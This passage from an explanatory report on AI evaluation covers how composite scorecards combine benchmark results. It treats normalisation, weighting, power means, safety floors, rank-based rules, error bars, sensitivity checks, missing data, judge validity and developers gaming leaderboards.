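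Fixed ranges avoid this. *Seclens* (2026), which scores language models on finding security flaws in software, uses fixed caps for measures such as cost so that adding or removing other models doesn't change a model's score. But somebody has to choose the caps, and the choice can change the ranking. C leads B by 0.002 with a cost cap of $3, but B leads with any cap above $3.33. A cap also hides differences beyond it. With the $3 cap, a system that costs $3 per task and one that costs $30 would both get 0.

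The ends of a range are easier to defend if they correspond to real levels of performance. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) suggests a strong existing system as the lower end and a team of experts as the upper end. A score of 0.5 then means halfway between the two.

A missing result can also raise a total, as it did in Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety average. *Seclens* drops any dimension that has no data and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. Under this rule, A's mean on the fixed ranges would rise from 0.534 to 0.618 if its cost alone were missing, so a company could raise its product's score by not publishing the price.

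### Weights as exchange rates

A weight is an exchange rate between dimensions over the chosen range. It determines how much of one quality makes up for a given loss of another. To gain 0.01, or one point on a 100-point composite, a system must improve on one dimension by

0.01 × range ÷ weight

The table gives the improvement needed under three schemes. The last scheme weights reasoning at 50%, creativity at 10%, knowledge at 30%, and cost and refusals at 5% each.

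| Improvement worth one point | Equal weights, worst-to-best scaling | Equal weights, fixed ranges | Reasoning-heavy weights, fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.7 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Creativity | 6 Elo | 100 Elo | 200 Elo |
| Knowledge | 0.45 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| Cost per task | 10.5 cents | 15 cents | 60 cents |
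| Refusals | 0.45 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

The reasoning-heavy weights put A first with 0.565, ahead of C with 0.542 and B with 0.520. Each system has now come first under a scheme that a builder could defend.

Anyone who publishes an equal-weight composite is also choosing how to trade one score against another. On the fixed ranges, equal weights make one percentage point of refusals worth three cents per task. With worst-to-best scaling, they make it worth 23 cents. Few builders would state either figure and defend it.

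C's low price explains how it can rank first. C complies with ten of every 100 harmful requests, while B complies with one. This difference lowers C's equal-weight total by only 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, or 1.8 points. C is 30 cents cheaper per task than B, which adds 2 points and so outweighs the loss from the extra failures.

A good argument for equal weights is that nobody can tune them to favour a product. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, uses them as a transparent baseline. But a scorecard's builder can still tune the ranges, or split one quality into two dimensions to count it twice. Equal weights protect against manipulation only if the builder also fixes the ranges and dimensions before seeing the results.

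A scorecard can have several sets of weights for users with different needs. *Seclens* uses different weights for different roles, so a model's score can depend on who is choosing it.

### Means that penalise weak scores

In an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one dimension cancels a loss of 0.1 on another, however low the second score is. The geometric mean of five equally weighted scores is the fifth root of their product. Halving any one score has the same effect, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the mean as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

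Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both in one family of means:

mean = ((score 1ᵖ + score 2ᵖ + … + score nᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

In a power mean, lowering the exponent *p* reduces how much a high score can compensate for a low one. The power mean is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. As *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score.

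The table applies these rules to the scores on the fixed ranges, with equal weights:

| Rule | System A | System B | System C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.534 | 0.634 | 0.636 | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.4665 | 0.5973 | 0.5965 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.402 | 0.565 | 0.560 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | B |
| Arithmetic mean with a floor of 95% on refusals | 0.534 | 0.634 | excluded | B |

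*The Token Efficiency Index* calculates both an arithmetic and a geometric mean, and treats a large disagreement between the two rankings as a sign that some high totals depend on strong scores offsetting weak ones. This is a useful check. In the table, A loses the most when the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean, because of its cost score of 0.20. B and C swap places, but their totals are so close under both means that the swap matters little.

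One argument for a geometric mean is that every dimension may be necessary. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) rates a model's answers on four kinds of evidence, and argues that the total should be zero if any one of them is entirely absent. Suppose three components are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.1. The paper rejects the minimum because one badly calibrated component could then decide the result. Fourati adds that a minimum shows no progress until the weakest score improves. The first problem appears in the table, where the minimum for both B and C is their creativity score, which is low mainly because the Elo range extends to 2500.

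Zeros are also a problem for a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Worst-to-best scaling gives a 0 to the worst system in each category, and each of the three systems is worst at something, so all three geometric means are zero. Builders usually replace zeros with a tiny positive number, but the choice of number can greatly affect the combined scores.

Fourati recalculated a score for OpenAI's GPT-5 from ratings of ten cognitive abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged to 58% as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence. GPT-5 had a zero for storing long-term memories, which Fourati replaced with a very small constant. The geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. The 16% depends partly on the constant. The geometric mean would have been 8% with a constant a thousand times smaller, and about 40% with one 10,000 times larger.

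Fourati averages the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1 rather than choosing a single value. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He supports the method by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and need not match. Fourati also plots the mean against *p*, which is more informative because a steep fall shows at once that a system has a serious weakness.

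A builder must also decide whether more of a quality is better. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a safety score with a model's capability in a weighted geometric mean:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

The user sets *w*. With *w* at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 gets 76 if its capability is 35, and 61 if its capability is 58. The capability figure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so a higher result raises a model's place in a general ranking but lowers its score here. Penalizing capability makes sense for risk assessors, because an unsafe model can do more harm if it is more capable, but buyers need a separate composite that rewards it.

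### Why an average can't replace a floor

None of these means guarantees a minimum level of safety. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves this for every weighted arithmetic mean in which at least two dimensions have a positive weight. The proof, which Lonkar calls compensatory masking, has four steps:

1. Call the weight of the critical dimension *w*. Since other dimensions also have some weight, *w* is less than 1.
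2. Imagine a system that scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on everything else. Its total is 1 − *w*.
3. Imagine a second system that scores *b* on every dimension, where *b* is above 0 but below 1 − *w*. Its total is *b*.
4. The first system ranks higher, because 1 − *w* is greater than *b*. But it fails the critical dimension completely, and the second system does not.

If safety has a weight of 20%, a system with a safety score of 0 and perfect scores on the other four scores 0.80 overall and beats one that scores 0.79 on all five. Raising the weight makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out. At 90%, the unsafe system scores 0.10 and still beats one that scores 0.09 on all five.

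The proof shows that a bad ranking can happen, not that it often does. The table suggests that one doesn't require an extreme case. If C refused only 40% of harmful requests, its equal-weight arithmetic mean on the fixed ranges would be 0.536, still above A's 0.534. Its geometric mean would be 0.507 against A's 0.466, and its minimum 0.37 against A's 0.20. All three rules would rank C above A, mainly because C is cheaper, even though C would comply with 60 of every 100 harmful requests and A with three.

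A floor of 95% on refusals would exclude such a system. With the refusal rates in the original table, A and B pass and C fails. The composite then ranks only A and B, with B first under equal weights and A first under reasoning-heavy weights. Lonkar likewise allows a composite to rank systems that have already met the requirements, but says "it should not determine feasibility".

A floor is arbitrary, since a system at 94.9% fails and one at 95.0% passes. But a builder can explain what a 95% floor permits, which is five failures in every 100 harmful requests. The exchange rates in a composite are just as arbitrary and much harder to see. As a safeguard, Lonkar fixes all limits before anyone looks at the results, so that nobody can move a floor to help a favoured system pass.

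A system whose true failure rate is too high can also pass by luck, so Lonkar compares the floor with a confidence bound rather than the measured rate. If the testers sent each system 100 harmful requests, A's three failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7.6% at 95% confidence, and B's single failure with a rate of up to 4.7%, so only B passes. With 1,000 requests and the same percentages, A's bound would be about 4% and it would pass too. A scorecard with several floors needs a stricter bound for each one, because every extra floor is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck.

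Floors can do more than protect safety. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) lists three ways to rank search systems on accuracy and cost:

- set a limit on cost and rank the remaining systems by accuracy
- set a minimum accuracy and rank the remaining systems by cost
- combine everything into one score, possibly after excluding systems with such limits

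Only the third method can rank every system, but the first two need no exchange rate between scores and may be enough for a buyer with a firm budget. After C is eliminated, a limit of $1 per task leaves only B, while a minimum reasoning score of 55% instead leaves only A.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and formulas for its index, which makes the index a good example of these choices. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category has a weight of 25%.

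| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office tasks across several apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Make changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Complete technical tasks through a command line |
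| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out research tasks through a command line |
| | CritPt | 10% | Solve hard physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% and 5% | Recall facts (10%) and avoid false answers (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions |

When the four categories are weighted equally, each counts for 25%. If the nine evaluations were weighted equally instead, knowledge work would count for 33% and the other categories for 22% each. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the category weights to 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% for general tasks, to emphasise work that agents do. In October it returned to weighting the four categories equally.

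Eight of the nine evaluations already produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts with the fixed range from the worked example:

normalised score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

One hundred Elo points are therefore 5% of the range, and at a weight of 15% they move the index by 0.75 points. A system could gain as much by scoring 5 percentage points higher on FrontierCode, 7.5 higher on HLE-Diamond or 15 higher on AutomationBench-AA.

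The range also limits how many points a near-perfect record can get. The scale fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at a rating of 1000. Under the standard Elo formula, a system that won 99% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 would have a rating of about 1800 and get 9.7 of the 15 available points. This figure is approximate because Artificial Analysis fits its ratings with a related but more complex model. Still, part of the gap between today's best systems and 100 comes from the conversion rather than from tasks they can't do.

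In some of the evaluations, success on one part of a task can't compensate for certain failures on another. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent works in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, it gets the percentage of objectives it completed. FrontierCode also gives zero to a software change that fails any essential check.

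GDP.pdf counts an answer as a pass only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 13 criteria. If a system met each one 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only about half the tasks.

But these rules don't create a floor for the overall index. Suppose an agent breaks a guardrail in 20% of AutomationBench-AA tasks and completes the rest perfectly. It scores 80% and loses 5% × 20 = 1 point of the index. It could recover that point by gaining 133 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, for example by writing better-presented reports. A buyer who worries about agents overstepping their limits therefore needs the share of tasks with a broken guardrail, which can't be worked out from the index or even from the AutomationBench-AA score.

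Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its index is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. This may be true for office, coding and science tasks. The weights are published, so anyone can recalculate the total with their own. But the index can't replace the five-part scorecard, because it doesn't test creativity or whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Ranks instead of scores

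A builder can avoid normalisation by using only the systems' rank order on each dimension. In the table of three systems, A beats B on reasoning and knowledge but loses on the other three dimensions. Across all pairwise comparisons, B has a mean win rate of 60%, A has 50% and C has 40%.

Adding D shows why a win rate depends on the rivals. A beats D on all five dimensions, but B beats D on only three, because D is better at reasoning and knowledge. A's win rate rises to 10 of 15, or 67%, while B's stays at 60%, so A again overtakes B because of a system that nobody would choose.

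The same thing happens with real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by the accuracy, speed and brevity of their answers on 57 academic subjects. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among the 15 most accurate models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. The models are old, but the reversals come from the arithmetic and would affect new models too.

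Pairwise majority avoids this problem because it compares two systems at a time, regardless of the others, and ranks the one that wins on more dimensions higher. B beats A, C and D by three dimensions to two, so it comes first with or without D. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the other by two measures to one, so none of them is best.

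Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, shows that no rule based only on rankings can escape all such difficulties. If there are at least three systems and two dimensions, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking.
- If every dimension places one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
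- The order of two systems depends only on how each dimension ranks those two.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

Mean win rate breaks the third condition, as D showed, and pairwise majority breaks the first when it goes in circles.

The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the systems, so it doesn't imply that every ranking is arbitrary or that composites are impossible. A weighted mean on fixed ranges also uses the distances between systems, and adding D doesn't change the order of A and B. However, the builder must supply exchange rates between the scores.

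The theorem also shows only that a rule must fail for some combination of rankings, which may never occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues point out that benchmark metrics follow patterns. For example, circles can't arise when the number of metrics is odd and the models can be lined up so that each metric has one best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones.

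Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and was consistent 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Circles are therefore most likely when a scorecard combines very different qualities, as the company's card does.

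When the majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a system that beats every other one. If there is none, the builder can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. This is less satisfying than a single winner, but it doesn't hide a real conflict. Gordienko and colleagues tried the method on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. It produced a full ranking on 40 datasets, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

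Rankings don't show how large each lead is, though, and a buyer may need to know. B's lead over C on refusals would count as one vote whether C refused 98% of harmful requests or none. So rank-based rules need a safety floor as much as averages do.

### Dynascore and the price of a trade-off

If a weighted total depends on exchange rates, a builder needs some way to find them. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, tried to estimate them from the models themselves. Their platform, from Facebook AI and Stanford, measured language models on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined the results in a "Dynascore":

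1. Turn every measure into something of which more is better. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 gigabytes.
2. Sort the models by performance.
3. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign.
4. Average these ratios to get the exchange rate. If half a gigabyte goes with one point of performance, each gigabyte saved is worth two points.
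5. Convert all measures into points of performance and take a weighted average.

By default, Ma and colleagues give performance half the weight and split the rest among the other measures, because they feared that equal weights would favour models that are fast and need almost no memory but are useless.

The Dynascore method was chosen over z-scores, which give each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. An extreme value can distort z-scores badly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model T5 had an average z-score of −0.07 because it used so much memory. A program that always gave the same answer got 0.10, although its performance score was 32 to T5's 67. The Dynascore put T5 ahead, 37.5 to 22.8.

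The three systems in the table illustrate the exchange rate, with reasoning as the measure of performance. A scores six points more than C and costs $2.10 more, or 35 cents per point. C scores eight points more than B and costs 30 cents less, which counts as 3.75 cents per point under this method. The average is about 19 cents, so a dollar saved is worth roughly five points of reasoning. When all five dimensions are combined using the default weights, A scores 65.2, C scores 62.6 and B scores 60.8.

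The second ratio shows a flaw in the method. C is cheaper than B and better at reasoning, so the ratio does not measure a trade-off. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a gain in performance would have required a sacrifice if everything else had stayed equal. They call the resulting rates a starting point that users should adjust.

A more serious problem is that the Dynascore's rates reflect the systems developers have built rather than what users want. A bank may value an extra point on refusals far more than the rates imply. The rates also change whenever someone adds a model, a weakness the Dynascore shares with worst-to-best scaling.

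Dynascore also didn't solve the problem of compensation, where high scores on some measures make up for a low score on another. On a test of recognising whether a text is positive or negative, a simple model called FastText scored 53 for performance, and a program that always gave the same answer scored 36. The program still got the higher Dynascore, 57.9 against 57.4, because its answers never changed when the testers altered names or added typing errors, which earned it perfect scores for fairness and robustness. Requiring a minimum performance score above 36 would have excluded the program.

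The most useful feature of *Dynaboard* was probably that it let users set their own weights and see the models re-ranked at once. Changing a weight changes how much a point on one score is worth relative to the others, and weights are easier to choose when users can see that trade-off. After the 95% floor has removed C, a buyer who doesn't need creativity is choosing between A and B. A scores 14 points more on reasoning and four more on knowledge, but costs $1.80 more per task. If the buyer values both kinds of points equally, A is worth the extra money only if each point is worth more than ten cents per task to them.

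## Testing whether the ranking holds up

In the example with three invented systems, C beat B by 0.636 to 0.634 under equal weights and fixed ranges. Before publishing that ranking, a builder should check whether it would change with another sample of test items, other reasonable weights or another treatment of missing results. The builder should also check the grading and anything that has changed since the test.

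### Sampling error

A system's pass rate depends partly on which items the test happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the pass rate on such a sample and the rate on the whole set. It follows in three steps:

1. Suppose a system would pass a share *p* of all possible items. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average squared distance from *p*, called the variance, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).
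2. Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*.
3. The standard error is the square root of the result.

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

About 95% of samples give a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

| Items | Standard error at 90% | 95% margin at 90% | 95% margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | ±3.4 points | ±5.7 points |
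| 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The formula is unreliable when there are very few failures, and the bound from the section on safety works better then.

The items must also be independent. Suppose a test has ten questions about each of 100 contracts, and a system always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then has only as much information as 100 independent items, so the margin for a score of 90% is ±6 points instead of ±2. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error.

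### More runs and more items

Running the same items again removes only part of the error. Miller splits the variance into differences between items and differences between runs on the same item:

variance of the mean = (variance between items + variance between runs ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Running each item more than once reduces the margin of error in a system's score. In Miller's example, a system's chance of passing an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 between runs of the same item. With 100 items and one run each, the margin of error is ±9.8 points. Unlimited runs of those items would reduce it to ±5.7 points, as would using 300 items with one run each.

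A common mistake is to count 100 items with ten runs each as 1,000 items. In this example, that would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct 3.2. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to steady the score, because the variance between items can triple if the model then always gives its likelier answer.

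NIST's statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report* summarises the first as performance on the fixed set of questions and the second as performance on the wider range of questions like them. Repeated runs are enough to support a claim about benchmark accuracy, but two models can differ clearly on that measure without a clear difference in generalised accuracy. A buyer almost always needs to know generalised accuracy, because the buyer's own tasks won't be in the benchmark.

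Extra runs also help more on some tests than on others. The models NIST examined averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. Their answers to the same question varied more between runs on the argument test, so repeating that test would reduce the error more.

Adding test items may not be enough to make rankings of AI agents reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For ranking models separately from their harnesses, unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because each benchmark covered so few harnesses.

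Suppose lasting differences between models have a variance of 1, and the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others is also 1. Averaging over two harnesses halves the second variance, so reliability can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks the tester adds. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.80.

The results of Hardy and colleagues also support composites. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a statistical model and the benchmarks the paper describes in detail had only two or three harnesses each. Rankings of complete systems, each with its own harness, were already reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99.

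### Comparing two systems on the same items

If two systems answer the same items, a builder can compare them item by item. Suppose A passes 450 of 500 items (90%) and B passes 435 (87%):

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 425 | 25 |
| A fails | 10 | 40 |

Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 3 points with a margin of ±3.9, so B could be the better system. But the systems agree on 465 items, and those say nothing about which is better. Using the difference on each item, the standard error is

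√((35 ÷ 500 − 0.03²) ÷ 500) = 1.2 points

and the margin is ±2.3 points. A's lead is now larger than the noise, without a single extra test. Miller recommends this paired method wherever possible. It requires item-by-item results, which most scorecards don't publish.

Even with pairing, small tests can miss sizeable differences. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions. With 198 questions and one run each, the difference must be at least 13.2 points for the test to detect it that often. Running each question ten times lowers this threshold to 7.5 points.

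### The error of a composite

The errors of the parts carry over into the total. If they are independent,

standard error of the composite = √((weight 1 × error 1)² + (weight 2 × error 2)² + …)

With five equal weights and a standard error of 3 points on each part, the standard error of the composite score is √(5 × 0.6²) = 1.3 points. The average is more precise than its parts because some of their errors cancel out. With the reasoning-heavy weights from the previous section, the error would be 1.8 points, since half the total depends on one test.

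The errors in the five scores may not be independent. A model judge biased toward one system's style could raise that system's scores for both creativity and safety. If all five errors were perfectly correlated, the composite would still have the full 3-point error.

If two systems' scores have independent standard errors of 1.3 points each, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.9 points, so any gap below about 3.7 points could be noise. C leads B by only 0.2 points. Even if C's true lead were 0.2 points, C would outscore B on a new test of the same size only about 54% of the time.

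### Sensitivity to weights

More test items can't settle a ranking that depends on the weights. In the example, C leads B only if

0.08 × reasoning + 0.10 × efficiency > 0.03 × creativity + 0.05 × knowledge + 0.09 × safety

where each word stands for the weight of that dimension. Under equal weights the two sides are 0.036 and 0.034. If the builder raises the safety weight from 20% to 25% and shrinks the other four equally to 18.75%, they become 0.034 and 0.038, and B leads. The order changes at a safety weight of 21.7%. Nobody could defend 20% against 22%, so nobody can defend C's first place either.

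Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a composite under all the choices that a reasonable builder might make. If each weight can vary between 10% and 30%, the result ranges from C leading B by 3.4 points to B leading C by 3.0 points, and A always comes last. Across all possible sets of weights, including unreasonable ones, C beats B in 51% and A beats B in 16%. For these ranges, B and C are best described as level and A as behind, unless the user cares mostly about reasoning.

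Leaving out one dimension at a time shows which result depends on which score:

| Left out | System A | System B | System C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.534 | 0.634 | 0.636 | C |
| Reasoning | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.655 | B |
| Creativity | 0.583 | 0.693 | 0.703 | C |
| Knowledge | 0.533 | 0.668 | 0.683 | C |
| Efficiency | 0.618 | 0.593 | 0.570 | A |
| Safety | 0.425 | 0.545 | 0.570 | C |

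Removing efficiency reverses the whole order, so A ranks last because of its price. The builder should repeat the check with other scaling ranges and types of average, since worst-to-best scaling alone moved C from first place to last.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, applied such checks to a composite that ranks 158 benchmarks by how useful they still are. One component of the composite ignores gaps between models smaller than 2% of the observed range. When they varied this cut-off from 0.5% to 5%, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.958 or higher, and at least nine of the original top ten benchmarks stayed in the top ten.

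A high rank correlation is good evidence for the broad order, but it can hide a change at the top. If the first two of 20 systems swap places and the rest stay put, the correlation is still above 0.998. Scorecard builders should therefore also report how often each system comes first.

### Missing results

Few systems have results on every test. Zhu and colleagues collected the scores that developers reported for 117 models. Only 61 of them had a reported score on AIME 2025, a popular mathematics test.

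Suppose that nobody has published C's knowledge score, which would have been 0.45. B's composite is 0.634.

| Treatment of the gap | Knowledge score used | C's composite | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the dimension for C | none | 0.683 | ahead by 0.049 |
| Fill in the average of A and B | 0.52 | 0.650 | ahead by 0.016 |
| Score it as zero | 0 | 0.546 | behind by 0.088 |
| True score | 0.45 | 0.636 | ahead by 0.002 |

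Dropping the dimension rewards C for a missing score in its second-weakest area. Filling in the average rewards C less, but it assumes that C resembles its rivals. A better estimate would use C's other scores and carry a wider margin of error. Counting a missing score as zero removes any reward for hiding a bad result, but it penalizes a small developer whose model nobody has tested.

Mushkani's *AI Pluralism Index* (2026), which rates how far AI developers let affected people influence their decisions, reports a range of scores when some results are unknown. It calculates one score with all unknowns set to 0, another with them set to 1, and a third from the known results alone. C would get a range of 0.546 to 0.746, a known-only score of 0.683 and a coverage of four out of five. For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends using the lowest score and requiring a minimum coverage.

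Scoring a missing item as zero suits that index well, because the index gives credit for public documents and a missing document is a finding. A missing benchmark score is weaker evidence, so a general ranking is fairer if it compares two systems only on the tests both have taken. That approach doesn't suit a safety floor, because a system without a result hasn't shown that it meets the floor.

### Errors in tasks, simulation and judging

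In August 2026, Caban, in *Measurement Without Validity*, argued that errors in agent tests multiply. A test may use flawed tasks, simulate its users badly and then judge the results wrongly. Caban rates each stage from 0 to 1 and proposes that

total validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judging validity

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, the total is at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

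The formula assumes that failures at the three stages are independent, and this matters a great deal. Read the three losses as shares of 100 test items that go wrong at each stage:

| Where the faults fall | Items sound at all three stages |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 42 |
| On the same items as far as possible | 70 |
| Never on the same item | 25 |

Different faults could well affect the same items, because a vaguely worded task is hard both to simulate and to judge. More of the test would then be sound than the supposed upper limit allows. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound and doesn't claim to have proved it.

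His three ratings also measure different things. One compares sets of tasks, another compares simulated users with real ones, and the third measures agreement between graders, so their product isn't a share of anything. When he applies them to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, he takes the task figure from airline tasks and the simulation figure from retail tasks.

Caban also could not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. Three of the four benchmarks involved use a fixed rule to grade answers, so there is no second grader to compare with. The fourth uses a language model to grade some answers, but nobody had published a comparison with human graders.

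Caban cites a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and another that swapping the simulated user changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points. A fixed scoring rule can also be consistent and still wrong. For example, a rule that looks for "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about France. In a comparison that Caban cites, this kind of text matching agreed with human graders barely more often than chance. A model judge did much better, but still agreed with people less than two people agreed with each other.

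A builder can avoid the independence assumption by having people follow a random sample of items through all three stages and count how many are sound at every stage. They should count separately for each system, because errors that affect all systems alike lower the scores but may not change the ranking.

Replacing the judge is an easier check. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three model judges in its Intelligence Index with a newer one and updated one of the tests. Most models moved by less than a point, and the same ones stayed at the top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The choice of judge evidently has little effect on the broad ranking, but it may affect a lead of one or two points.

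### Revised indices and saturated tests

The top score on an index can fall while systems improve. Claude Opus 5 led the August version of the Intelligence Index with 63 points. In October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests in between.

Changing the weights is enough to lower a model's score. Raschka's (2026) gallery of language-model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, which weights four categories equally: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. Under the June weights, the same results would give a total of about 27.2, so the switch to equal weights would lower the model's score by about a point.

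Comparing published totals also requires checking which release of a model was scored, since a preview and the final release may share a name but behave differently. Raschka keeps scores from different versions of the index in separate fields for a similar reason, and matches the exact model and version before each update.

Rescoring old systems on the new tests can show that an apparent decline is really a gain. Suppose a system scored 60 on the old version and its successor scores 54 on the new one, an apparent drop of 6 points. If the old system scores only 48 on the new version, the successor has gained 6. However, rescoring takes time and money. On November 2, 2026, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery with a page at Artificial Analysis had a total for version 5.0.

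Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June because it no longer separated the leading models well enough, a problem called saturation. Zhu and colleagues measured saturation by averaging the reported scores, with more weight for stronger models. The average was about 92% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, compared with 38% on Humanity's Last Exam. Ten models had reported GSM8K scores, and 17 of the 45 pairs were too close to count as different.

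The figures come from developers' own reports, and some are based on very few models. HumanEval, an old coding test, gets a perfect score for separating models, but only because the four models with reported results happened to score differently.

The effect of a saturated test on a composite depends on how scores are normalised. Suppose the systems score 95% to 97% on knowledge and 40% to 70% on reasoning, and each dimension has half the weight. On a fixed range from 0 to 100, knowledge can separate two systems by at most one point in the composite and reasoning by 15, so knowledge has little effect on the ranking. With worst-to-best scaling, the 2-point gap in knowledge counts as much as the 30-point gap in reasoning. On a test of 1,000 items, much of that 2-point gap could be noise.

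### Optimising for the score

Developers can also improve a score without making a better system. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes. It used data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers, according to a summary from Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena's operators allowed a few preferred providers to test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider tested 27 private versions, the most extreme case. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

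Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. If ten variants would each pass 90% of all possible items, the highest-scoring one will pass about 94 of 100 test items on average. On a new 100-item test, that same variant would pass about 90.

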